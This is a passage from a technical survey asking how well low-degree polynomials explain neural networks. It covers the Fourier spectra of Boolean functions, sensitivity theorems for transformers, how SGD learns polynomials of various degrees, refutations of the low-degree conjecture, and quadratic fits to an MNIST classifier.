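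For ReLU networks of this kind without biases, a quadratic explains at least 87.6% of the variance. The variance at degree k is c_k²/k! times a sum over pairs of units, in which each pair contributes the product of its two output weights and the k-th power of the correlation between the units' inputs. For even k above 2, this power is never larger than the square, so the ratio of the variance at each higher even degree to the variance at degree two is no larger than it is for a single ReLU. Odd degrees above one contribute no variance. The function |z|, a sum of two ReLUs, attains this minimum.

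Negative output weights remove the guarantee, because the low-degree parts of different units can cancel. With two inputs and enough units with positive and negative output weights, a network can approximate a function that rises and falls m times in one circle around the origin, for any even m. Such a function has no components below degree m.

### Majorities, halfspaces and shallow circuits

The majority function outputs +1 or −1 according to which value most of its n bits have (n is odd). Adding noise to the input reveals its weights. Let y be a copy of x in which each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and is otherwise redrawn at random. On average, a product of k bits of x times the same product in y equals ρᵏ, so the average of f(x)f(y) is the sum of ρᵏ times the weight at degree k. When n is large, the vote totals of x and y behave like two Gaussians with correlation ρ, and a short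 geometric argument gives the average for majority:

(2/π) · arcsin ρ = (2/π) · (ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …)

Matching powers of ρ gives a weight of 2/π, about 64%, at degree one, 10.6% at degree three and 4.8% at degree five. The total weight above degree d falls slowly, as about 0.51/√d. A polynomial therefore needs a degree of about 26 to explain 90% of the variance and about 2,600 to explain 99%.

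Majority is a special case of a halfspace, a function that outputs +1 when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. Every linear classifier computes a halfspace. A theorem of Yuval Peres on noise implies that a polynomial of degree of order 1/ε² can approximate any halfspace with mean-squared error below ε, however many inputs it has. The same argument gives a degree of order m²/ε² for any yes-or-no function of m halfspaces, because noise can change the function's output only by changing the output of at least one halfspace. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) proves that a degree independent of the number of inputs is also enough for thresholds of higher-degree polynomials, and for input bits that are more likely to take one value than the other.

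Every halfspace has at least half of its weight at degrees zero and one, by the standard bound. *A Two-regime Khintchine Inequality* (Fang and Wang, 2026) raised this bound to 0.551. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm conjectured that the minimum is 2/π, the limit for majority, and this was still open in August 2026.

Small constant-depth circuits are another large class. They combine bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of wires into a gate but a fixed number of layers h. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved in 1993 that a circuit with M gates has weight at most 2M · 2^(−t^(1/h)/20) above degree t, in the form stated in *On (not) computing the Mobius function using bounded depth circuits* (2011). Their proof uses Håstad's switching lemma. By this lemma, fixing most of a circuit's inputs at random usually leaves a function that has low degree, because its output can be determined by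 reading a few of the remaining bits.

The bound is strong for very large n but useless at ordinary sizes. For two layers and 1,000 gates, it guarantees less than 1% of the weight above degree t only once t reaches about 124,000. Avishay Tal later reduced the required degree to order (log M)^(h−1) · log(1/ε), as restated in *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models* (2026). In the 1,000-gate example, this comes to about 66, times an unspecified constant. Degree 66 counts as low in theoretical work because the required degree grows so slowly with M, but nobody could read a polynomial of that degree. *Criticality of AC0 formulae* (2022) gives sharper bounds for formulas, in which each gate feeds only one other.

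These theorems assume uniformly random bits. Chukhin extends Tal's bound to independent bits that equal 1 with a fixed probability other than 1/2. But the inputs of real networks are rarely independent, and *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) warns that the result may not hold for the distribution a network trains on.

### Parity and average sensitivity

Parity is the product of all n bits, so its Fourier expansion has a single term, of degree n. The best approximation of any lower degree is the constant 0, which explains none of the variance. Training a network to compute parity can take a great deal of computation, but a ReLU network with one hidden layer of about n units can represent it by adding up the bits and applying a zigzag function that changes direction at each whole number.

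Most functions of n bits are nearly as hard to approximate. If we choose each input's output with its own coin toss, the weight spreads evenly over all 2ⁿ terms, most of which have degree near n/2. For 20 bits, only about 2% of the weight is at degree five or below. There are similar counterexamples for Gaussian inputs. The Hermite weight of cos(γz) is centered near degree γ² when γ is large, so a wave with γ = 5 has most of its weight around degree 25.

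Parity and majority differ in how often a small change in the input changes the output. The sensitivity of a ±1-valued function at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. The average of this number over all inputs, called the average sensitivity, limits how much weight the function can have at high degree.

Flipping bit i changes the sign of every Fourier term that contains it and leaves the others alone. So half the difference between f before and after the flip is the sum of the terms containing i, and by Parseval's identity the average square of this half-difference is the weight on those terms. For a ±1-valued function it is also the probability that the flip changes the output. Adding up over all the bits counts a term of degree k exactly k times:

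average sensitivity = Σ k · (weight at degree k)

Each unit of weight above degree d contributes more than d to this sum, so the weight above degree d is at most the average sensitivity divided by d.

| Function of n bits | Average sensitivity | Where the weight lies |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | All at degree 1 |
| OR (as ±1) | n/2^(n−1) | Nearly all in the constant |
| Majority | about 0.8√n | 64% at degree 1, with a long tail |
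| Random function | about n/2 | Mostly near degree n/2 |
| Parity | n | All at degree n |

The rule can greatly overestimate the degree needed. For majority, it gives a degree that grows with √n, although a degree that doesn't depend on n is enough. Low average sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that a function is simple in other ways. Boppana proved that a circuit with M gates and h layers has average sensitivity of order at most (log M)^(h−1), but *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015) shows that the converse fails. Some functions with low average sensitivity are not close to any small constant-depth circuit, so a good low-degree approximation does not guarantee a short description in another language.

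If the polynomial has to be exact, the largest sensitivity at any input matters instead of the average. Hao Huang's 2019 theorem, which Rothvoss presents, completed a proof that the degree of a ±1-valued function is at most the square of its largest sensitivity.

### Theorems about transformers

Transformers have particular trouble learning parity, which led researchers to ask whether sensitivity is the obstacle. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that if a transformer computes a very sensitive function of a long input, moving its weights a tiny distance in a random direction changes its output a lot.

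The reason is layer normalization, which divides a transformer's internal values by their standard deviation. Attention averages over the whole input, so one bit among n usually has an effect of only about 1/n. A transformer can still be sensitive to every bit if the standard deviation is very small, because dividing by it magnifies these small effects. But that requires precisely chosen weights, and almost any small change to them increases the standard deviation.

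Their theorem measures fragility as the mean-squared change in the output, taking the input length to infinity first and then shrinking the change in the weights to zero. For outputs of +1 and −1, the fragility in this limit is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity, this lower bound is close to 1, the error of a model that always answers 0.

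Average sensitivity is also the average degree of the weight, so a transformer that withstands small changes to its parameters can't have much of its weight at degrees proportional to n. The theorem doesn't rule out degrees that grow more slowly. A function of 1,000 bits with all its weight at degree 30 has an average sensitivity of 30, which is only 0.03 when divided by n, yet no cubic explains any of its variance. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for explaining language models through interactions, cites Hahn and Rofin among the works that "establish that they are low degree". The theorem doesn't establish this in the sense that premise 1 requires. It also concerns encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and the shape of the training loss rather than the course of training.

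Hahn and Rofin's experiments agree with the theory at short lengths. They trained transformers on parity, majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, at lengths from 4 to 30. Fragility rose steadily with length for parity and stayed orders of magnitude lower for the others. When they trained transformers on samples from random functions of 10 bits, the learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, and smaller training sets lowered sensitivity further. This supports a weaker version of premise 1, that transformers tend to learn low-sensitivity functions when several functions fit the training data.

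But some of their transformers did learn parity. At length 25, 39 runs converged, and on average the fragility jumped just as the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin kept only runs with a mean-squared error of at most 0.001 on outputs of 0 and 1, so no polynomial of degree 24 or less can explain more than about 0.4% of the variance of these learned functions. Premise 1 is therefore false of these trained networks, even on average over inputs.

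Parity also becomes easy if the transformer can output intermediate steps. Hahn and Rofin trained one to output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends on only two values, the previous answer and the next bit, and fragility stayed low even at lengths around 300. The final answer still has degree n as a function of the original bits.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how sensitivity is distributed across inputs, not only its average. They proved that if a transformer with random weights is wide enough for its depth, then almost surely, at every sufficiently large input length N, it has some inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. The guaranteed number of these inputs grows as a power of N. Parity has none, so such a transformer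 almost surely fails to compute it on long inputs.

By the same argument, a random transformer almost surely fails to compute the function that returns the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. This function has degree one, so the theorem does not describe a preference for low degree. The theorem does not apply to majority, whose weight has a long tail, because majority has exponentially many insensitive inputs. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn both functions at moderate lengths, which suggests that the result for very long inputs is a poor guide to ordinary ones.

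The guaranteed inputs are also a vanishing fraction of all 2ᴺ inputs, so their existence alone implies nothing about average sensitivity. But an intermediate result in the same proof shows that any particular long input is insensitive in most random transformers, so a typical random transformer is insensitive on most inputs. This result applies to transformers before training. Kövér and colleagues found in experiments that the tendency persists after training, but they did not prove it.

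According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) studied sensitivity for functions of inputs other than bit strings and found that lower sensitivity went with greater robustness and flatter minima of the loss.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers that learn from noisy bits, each flipped with probability p. This noise favors low degree whatever the architecture, because the predictor of f with the lowest mean-squared error multiplies each degree-k term by (1 − 2p)ᵏ. When p is 0.1, that predictor keeps 64% of the weight (the sum of squared coefficients) at degree one and about 1% at degree ten.

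## Which polynomials neural networks learn efficiently

A network can often represent a function that is hard to learn through training, such as the parity of many bits. Premise 1 is about the functions that networks do learn, so it would hold for every successfully trained network if networks could learn only low-degree polynomials in a reasonable time.

The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, it computes how the error on one or more examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Theorists measure efficiency by how the number of examples or steps grows with the number of inputs, n. Most of their theorems concern two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer, and inputs that are independent random bits or Gaussians. The bounds omit constant factors and often logarithmic ones, so they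 are better for comparing targets than for planning a training run.

### Very wide networks

If a network is very wide and its random starting weights have a suitable scale, training can fit the data while barely changing any single weight. The network then behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights, which is a linear model. The starting weights fix a set of features of the input, and training only adjusts their coefficients. This model is also a kernel method, meaning its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. For a standard fully connected network, rotating both inputs together doesn't change their similarity, so the similarity treats all input directions alike.

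Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) showed in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that, for examples with n input variables spread evenly over a sphere, no rotation-invariant kernel method can do noticeably better than the best polynomial of degree k if the number of examples is well above nᵏ but well below nᵏ⁺¹. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method, does as well as that polynomial. With a thousand input variables, learning a cubic therefore takes about a billion examples. Such a cubic has about 167 million terms of degree exactly three, and a method that treats all directions alike has to allow for all of them, even when the target depends on only three variables.

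In this regime premise 1 is true in a strong form. For any target, kernel ridge regression learns a function close in mean-squared error to the target's low-degree part, because there are too few examples to learn anything else. The theorem doesn't carry over to MNIST, because real images are far from evenly spread over a sphere. If they were evenly spread, it would predict a roughly linear learned function, since MNIST has n = 784 inputs and 60,000 training images, which is more than n but fewer than n².

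Networks whose weights move further during training can learn beyond this limit. Suppose the target is a single ReLU unit. The best quadratic and the best cubic both fail to capture about 3.3% of its variance, so a kernel method given between n² and n⁴ examples does too. Ghorbani and colleagues contrast this with gradient descent on a single unit, which for suitable activations needs only about n log n examples to make the error small.

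### Staircases and leaps

The advantage comes from learning features, which happens when the first-layer weights grow on the inputs that matter. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares two functions of random bits, x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, when the learner isn't told which three of the n bits matter. Any method with fixed features needs on the order of n³ examples to learn either function. Given on the order of n examples, SGD learns the second function but not the first.

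The reason is the size of the gradient at the start of training. A hidden unit computes σ(w·x), with starting weights of size about 1/√n. The gradient for the weight w₁ is proportional to the average of the target times x₁ times σ′(w·x). If the target is x₁x₂x₃, multiplying by x₁ leaves x₂x₃. The average then keeps only the part of σ′(w·x) that varies with x₂x₃, which has size about w₂w₃, or 1/n. A single example adds noise of size about 1, and averaging over m examples reduces the noise to about 1/√m, so the gradient exceeds the noise only after about n² examples.

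If the target also contains x₁ on its own, the gradient for w₁ has constant size and w₁ soon grows. The term x₁x₂ then contributes a gradient for w₂ proportional to w₁, which is no longer small, so w₂ grows too. The term x₁x₂x₃ then makes w₃ grow in the same way.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its Fourier terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved that this property is necessary for learning a function from on the order of n examples, where n is the number of input bits, and sufficient except for a negligible set of coefficients. They assumed fresh examples at every step, a fixed number of relevant bits, and the mean-field regime, a way of scaling wide networks that lets the weights move substantially. The property has little to do with degree, so a polynomial of degree four can be easier to learn than a quadratic.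 For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, while x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz extended this to functions that add several inputs at once in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). The leap of a function is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. For Gaussian inputs, a new input counts as many times as its Hermite degree. They conjecture that SGD with fresh examples needs about n^(L−1) steps to learn a function of leap L, or about n steps when L is 1, again with negligible exceptions. The table applies the conjecture to three functions of degree six.

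| Target | Leap | Examples, fixed features | Examples, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁶ | n⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n⁶ | n² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | n⁶ | n |

With 100 inputs, the last column runs from ten billion down to a hundred, before constants.

They proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and particular sums of nested products, with a training procedure that handles one layer at a time and caps the size of the weights. Their experiments used ordinary SGD. In one, a network with 300 hidden units learned a function of 100 random bits:

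x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄

The error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned the next product, up to the product of 14 bits. Each of the four terms accounts for a quarter of the target's variance, so no cubic can explain more than 25% of it. A method with fixed features would need on the order of 100¹⁴ examples.

SGD tended to learn the lower-degree terms first, so a network stopped early in training would be closer to a low-degree polynomial than a fully trained one. But the low-degree terms also made the high-degree ones easier to learn.

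### One hidden direction

Other targets, called single-index models, depend on every input but only through one weighted sum. They have the form f(x) = g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector and the inputs are Gaussian. Finding u is the hard part, because once a network has found it, fitting g is a problem in one variable.

The information exponent of g is the lowest degree above zero at which its Hermite expansion has a non-zero coefficient. It is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for z² − 1 and 3 for z³ − 3z. As Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) recount in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, SGD with fresh examples needs about n of them when the exponent p is 1, and about n^(p−1) when p is at least 2. Smoothing the loss reduces the latter to n^(p/2). Because the exponent depends on the lowest degree present rather than the highest, adding a small linear term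 to a Hermite polynomial of degree 50 reduces its information exponent from 50 to 1.

A learner can do better by transforming the outputs first. Let y = z³ − 3z, where z = u·x. The average of y·z is 0, so the raw output has no linear correlation with the hidden direction. But the average of y³·z is 324, so cubing the outputs reveals the direction. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any such transformation can produce. Damian and colleagues showed that it is at most 2 for polynomials of any degree, and equals 2 only for even ones. With the best transformation, an algorithm that isn't a neural network finds the direction from about n^(s/2) examples when the generative exponent s is at least 2, and from about n when it is 1.

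SGD can produce a transformation of this kind by itself if it uses the same examples twice. If a unit starts with all its weights at zero, one step on an example with input x and output y makes its weight vector w proportional to y·x. When SGD uses the same example again, the unit's input w·x is proportional to y, so the gradient contains σ′ evaluated at a multiple of y, which is a non-linear transformation of the output.

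Dandi, Troiani and colleagues tested this in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024), using 5,000 input variables, 15,000 examples and the target z³ − 3z. After two steps on the same batch, a ReLU unit's weights were clearly correlated with the hidden direction u, but there was no correlation when each step used a fresh batch. Neither method learned the degree-four Hermite polynomial within a fixed number of steps, because it is even and reversing u leaves it unchanged. The theory behind the experiment also disproved a conjecture from the leap paper that reusing examples could reduce the number needed to n^(L/2) at best.

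A network whose weights correlate with the right direction may still predict inaccurately. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can reach a small error on any polynomial of one hidden direction with about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. The polynomial's degree affects only the constant. In the proof, the layers are trained separately, batches are reused and the units have specially chosen activations. In the paper's experiment, an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 units also learned z³ − 3z from roughly n examples when SGD reused them, but SGD with fresh examples had not found the direction even after n² examples.

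So for functions of one hidden direction, polynomials are among the easier targets, whatever their degree. Some functions that aren't polynomials are harder. Damian and colleagues and *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) both give the example of z²·exp(−z²), which has generative exponent 4, and there are smooth functions with any exponent. But other non-polynomials, such as the ReLU and the sigmoid, have exponent 1.

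*The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to functions of several hidden directions and shows that the resulting leap never exceeds the corresponding leap computed without transforming the outputs. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that when the outputs are very noisy, efficient algorithms may need far more examples than would suffice in principle, even when the earlier exponents are small.

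### General polynomials and deeper networks

A polynomial with no hidden structure still takes many examples to learn. *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (Yang and Li, 2026) studies general polynomials of degree k on a sphere in n dimensions. With m noisy examples, its network reaches a mean-squared error of order nᵏ/m, provided that m is at least of order n²ᵏ. This rate is nearly the best possible, because a general polynomial of degree k has on the order of nᵏ coefficients, and estimating that many numbers from m noisy examples leaves an error of about nᵏ/m.

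For a thousand inputs and degree three, the guarantee applies only with around 10¹⁸ examples or more. We can also learn little about ordinary training from the result, because the procedure projects the learned function onto a low-degree space at each stage. The network also has extra features. Without them, a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime couldn't fit terms of degree three, five and so on, because a ReLU without a bias is the sum of a linear function and an even one.

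Extra layers help a network learn a polynomial composed of simpler ones. In 2023 Wang, Nichani and Lee studied targets of the form g(p(x)), where p is a polynomial of degree k in n Gaussian inputs and g is a polynomial of degree q in one variable. They proved that for a large class of such p, a three-layer network trained one layer at a time needs about nᵏ examples, while kernel methods need about n^(kq). If p is quadratic and g is cubic, the target has degree six, but the network needs only about as many examples as it would for a quadratic. It first learns p as a feature and then only has to learn g, a function of one variable.

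### Low degree where the data run out

Training data often omit some kinds of input. Many functions then fit every example but differ on the omitted inputs, and the training method determines which one the network learns. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) found that networks often learn the minimum-degree interpolator. Of all the functions that match the data, this is the one with the least weight at the highest degree, with ties broken by the weight at the next degree down, and so on.

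Take the majority vote of three bits, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, and suppose that x₁ and x₂ are never both −1 in the training data. Then (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is 0 on every example, so adding any multiple of it changes nothing that training can detect. Adding x₃/2 times this product removes the cubic term and gives

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2

This quadratic agrees with majority on all six inputs that occur in training, but not on the other two, where x₁ and x₂ are both −1. The majority is −1 on both of those inputs, but the quadratic outputs +1 when x₃ is +1 and −3 when x₃ is −1.

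Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proved that training leads to the minimum-degree interpolator in random-features models, whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. They proved the same for diagonal linear networks, a simplified type without activations, when the target is linear. They also observed this tendency in transformers. It was weaker with very large learning rates or in mean-field networks, and the learned functions kept more weight at high degrees.

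This is evidence for a version of premise 1, but only when more than one function fits the examples. If the examples had covered all eight inputs, only the cubic would have fitted them. The preference for simpler functions also doesn't make the learned function correct. It could still help a user explain the network's behavior, since the network computes the simpler function.

A preference for low degree could also influence which internal variables a network uses. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) consider data generated from hidden bits by an unknown reversible function. Many sets of internal variables would fit such data equally well. They assume, but do not prove, that a network minimizes the total degree of the steps it uses to compute its answers.

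Under that assumption, a network with a single task gains nothing by computing the hidden bits first, because a direct solution never has a higher total degree. With many tasks, computing the hidden bits adds to the total degree only once, but can lower the degree of every task that uses them. For r hidden bits, the indirect route has the lower total degree once these reductions add up to more than r². With ten hidden bits, 101 tasks that each save one degree would be enough. Under further conditions on the tasks, such a network provably recovers the hidden bits, though the result is sensitive to the network's architecture.

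### Parity, and what gradients miss

The parity of k unknown bits out of n is a single product of those bits, with no lower-degree terms to learn first, so its leap is k. Under the leap conjecture, SGD needs about n^(k−1) fresh examples to learn it, which soon becomes impractical as k grows.

Other architectures have the same difficulty. With squared error and fresh examples, the gradient depends on the target only through averages of the target times some function of the inputs. If that function is scaled so that its average square is 1, its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, by Parseval's identity. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 bits out of 100, so the typical correlation with one of these 10-bit parities is at most about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever of them is the target.

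Abbe and colleagues used this kind of argument to show that any algorithm that learns only from such averages, with some error in each, needs resources of at least order nᵏ. The bound depends on the algorithm not knowing which bits matter. In the parity of all n bits, every bit matters, and some networks learn this parity efficiently if their weights start at random values of +1 and −1, although Gaussian starting weights may not work.

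Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can learn parity efficiently. With bits written as 0 and 1, parity is the sum of its bits modulo 2, which means 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the parity and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives one linear equation in the unknowns s₁ to sₙ, and n + 10 random examples determine all of them with probability above 99.9%. Solving the equations takes on the order of n³ operations, whatever the value of k.

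A problem can be hard for gradient methods without being hard for every algorithm, and a function's degree depends on the arithmetic used. The parity of k bits has degree k as a polynomial with real coefficients and degree one modulo 2. But Gaussian elimination works by adding equations together, so one wrong output can corrupt many of the results. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method fails even when random errors affect a vanishing fraction of the equations.

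### The low-degree conjecture

Gaussian elimination looked like an exception because noise breaks it, so perhaps low-degree polynomials could match every efficient algorithm that tolerates noise. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins turned this idea into a conjecture about detection problems, where the task is to decide whether data are pure noise or contain a hidden pattern. A typical example is deciding whether a random graph contains a planted group of vertices that are all joined to one another.

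Here a polynomial acts as a test whose variables are the entries of the data, such as the presence or absence of each edge in a graph. Its advantage is the difference between its average values with and without the pattern, divided by its standard deviation on pure noise. For graphs with n vertices, the general form of the conjecture assumes that in pure noise an independent fair coin toss decides each edge, and that relabeling the vertices doesn't change the distribution of patterned graphs. Suppose the best advantage of any polynomial of degree D stays bounded as n grows, and each edge of a patterned graph has some fixed probability ε of being replaced by a fresh coin toss. The conjecture was that no algorithm running in time n^(D/polylog(n)), where polylog(n) is a power of log n, can then distinguish the patterned graphs from pure noise with probability approaching 1.

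Buhai and colleagues refuted this conjecture. For any fixed ε above 0, they constructed patterned graphs on which polynomials of degree up to n^(1−O(ε)) have exactly zero advantage, although an algorithm detects the pattern in time n^(O(log n)). This running time, called quasi-polynomial, is longer than any fixed power of n but far shorter than the conjecture allowed.

The pattern encodes the values of a random polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Any t values of a random polynomial with t coefficients are independent and uniformly random, so a test that examines too few entries can't detect the pattern. An error-correcting algorithm can still recover the polynomial from many values, even when most of them are wrong.

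That left Hopkins's formal version, which says that a bounded advantage up to degree (log n)^(1+c), for some c > 0, rules out polynomial-time algorithms. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted that too. In Mao's graphs, every set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges is perfectly random, for any fixed whole number r ≥ 3. Yet a test can detect the pattern at small fixed noise rates in time proportional to n², the size of the input. The test records how about √n vertices connect to a much smaller group, multiplies some of these entries together, and uses Gaussian elimination modulo 2 to look for linear dependencies. Low noise leaves enough columns intact for the dependencies to survive, so Gaussian elimination can tolerate some noise.

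Both refutations concern the general conjecture, and low-degree tests may still match the best algorithms for many natural problems. Mao cites a 2026 theorem that supports a form of the conjecture under a stronger symmetry condition, where any rearrangement of the data's entries leaves the distribution unchanged. But arguments that relied on the general conjecture are now weaker. Damian and colleagues used it to argue that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect a hidden direction with far fewer than n^(s/2) examples, where s is the generative exponent. Their proof that low-degree tests need that many examples still holds, but it no longer gives a general reason to think that every efficient algorithm does.

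Even if the conjecture had been true, it would not have established premise 1, which is about how many inputs of a single example the learned function multiplies together. The conjecture was about how many entries of a whole dataset a test multiplies together. The theory of training does support the claim that networks prefer low-degree functions, especially when examples are scarce or leave gaps in the range of possible inputs. It does not support a limit on degree, because SGD can learn a product of 14 bits when the target function also contains simpler terms that build up to it.

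## How well low-degree polynomials match trained networks

The theory of training does not rule out networks learning high-degree functions, so we have to measure how closely low-degree polynomials match real networks. The training data gives one reason to expect a close match.

### Low-degree laws and the variables they use

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick start from Bayes' theorem. Suppose a process picks a label y, such as "seven", and then produces data x, such as an image of a seven. A classifier has to work backwards from x to the probability of each label:

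p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · p(y)

Physicists would call H_y(x) = −ln p(x | y) a Hamiltonian, the function that gives a system's energy. It is large when label y rarely produces data like x. The probability of label y given x is proportional to exp(−H_y(x) + ln p(y)). Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which exponentiates one score per label and rescales the results to add up to 1. The rest of the network therefore only has to compute −H_y(x) + ln p(y) for each label, which is a low-order polynomial if H_y is.

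Hamiltonians in physics typically have degree 2 to 4, as Shah (2024) recounts in *Survey on “why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*. The standard model of particle physics has a Hamiltonian of degree 4. Sums of many small independent effects tend towards a Gaussian distribution, whose Hamiltonian is quadratic. Locality also limits the number of terms, because things directly affect only what is near them. If each pixel of a 28-by-28 image interacted only with the pixels beside, above and below it, a quadratic would need 1,512 pairwise terms instead of 306,936.

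Shah agrees that many Hamiltonians have low degree, but objects that this is true only in the right variables. For example, crop growth may be easy to predict from soil quality and climate, but predicting it only from how other crops grew in earlier years requires a much more complicated function, even though the underlying law is the same.

Laws are rarely simple when written in terms of pixels or words. Suppose a pen stroke is present exactly when twenty particular pixels are all dark, with dark coded as 1 and light as 0. The variable "stroke present" has degree one in itself, but it is the product of the twenty pixel values, so it has degree twenty in the pixels. The physics argument makes it plausible that a network's task has low degree in some set of variables, but Premise 1 requires low degree in the network's inputs, because those are the variables that appear in the explanation.

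### A quadratic fitted to a digit classifier

On MNIST, pixels may be nearly good enough as inputs to a low-degree polynomial. If the images of each digit followed a Gaussian distribution, every H_y and the scores of an ideal classifier would be quadratic in the pixels. Belrose and Rigg note that a mixture of Gaussians models MNIST very well, and that people find its samples hard to tell from real digits.

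They trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST and looked for the linear and quadratic functions with the smallest mean-squared error against its outputs. The usual way to find such functions is to run the network on many inputs and fit a regression, but they showed how to calculate the coefficients from the weights when the inputs are Gaussian.

Write one output of the network as a constant plus Σ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), summed over the hidden units. The coefficients of the best linear fit are the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix times the covariances between the inputs and the output. Stein's lemma supplies the latter. When y and x_j are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of φ(y) with x_j is the covariance of y with x_j, multiplied by the average slope of φ. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, so its average slope is the fraction of inputs that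 activate it, pᵢ. After substitution the covariance matrix cancels, and the linear coefficients are

β = Σ aᵢ pᵢ wᵢ

The best linear approximation therefore treats every unit as linear and scales its contribution by how often it is active. Applying the lemma again gives the quadratic part, up to a constant:

½ Σ aᵢ dᵢ (wᵢ·(x − μ))²

Here μ is the average input and dᵢ is the probability density of unit i's input at 0, where the unit switches on. A unit that is almost always on or almost always off adds little curvature. For a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, p is 0.5 and d is 0.399, so the best quadratic includes the terms 0.5z and 0.20z².

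These short formulas hold for a single Gaussian. For a mixture with one Gaussian per digit, the covariances no longer cancel, and fitting a polynomial requires solving the full regression equations. That was feasible only for the linear fit, so Belrose and Rigg fitted the quadratic step by step on samples from the mixture.

At the end of training, the quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. If 5% is unexplained, the typical error is about 22% of the outputs' standard deviation.

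Much of this fit could come from the architecture rather than from training or the digits. A quadratic explains 96.7% of the variance of a single ReLU with Gaussian input. Averaged over the random weights, it explains the same share for an untrained network with one hidden layer, no biases and independent output weights with mean zero. This is because the cross terms between units average to zero at every degree, which leaves the same proportions as for a single unit. A high R² at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that training favors low-degree functions.

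Belrose and Rigg also fitted new approximations at intervals during training and tracked the unexplained variance, which is 1 minus R². The linear fit's unexplained variance began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit's hardly changed. With 64 images per step, this phase ran from roughly the first pass through the training images to the fourth. They interpret this as a shift from linear features to mostly quadratic ones, which agrees with the finding that SGD tends to learn lower-degree terms first.

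The results were less clear for the earliest part of training. Both fits improved in the first few hundred steps, so by this measure the network was becoming simpler. But the improvement disappeared under KL divergence, which compares predicted probabilities instead.

Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the linear fit identifies anything the network relies on. The fit's coefficients form a table of 784 pixels by ten digits, and a singular value decomposition breaks this table into ten directions in pixel space, ordered by strength. They removed the strongest directions from every test image and ran the original network on the result. Its accuracy fell below 50% with four directions removed and close to chance with all ten removed, although people could still read the digits.

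With all ten directions removed, the linear approximation gives every image the same scores, so it cannot tell them apart. The network could still have used hundreds of other directions and combined them with its non-linear units, but it also failed to classify the altered images. This is good evidence, beyond agreement on typical images, that the linear fit found inputs that matter to the network. It does not test individual coefficients or show that the network uses the same interactions as the quadratic.

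The 95% figure was measured on samples from the Gaussian mixture, not on real digits. Belrose and Rigg defend this choice by arguing that it stops the polynomial from fitting peculiarities of the dataset. That is reasonable for studying the network apart from its data, but premise 3 is about the inputs that matter, and for a network that classifies digits, those are real digits. The network was also shallow, with only one layer of non-linear units between pixels and scores.

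They also could not check whether a cubic polynomial would capture what the quadratic missed, because it would add about 80.6 million coefficients for each of the ten outputs. Results for single units don't settle the question in general, because how much a cubic term helps depends on the unit's bias.

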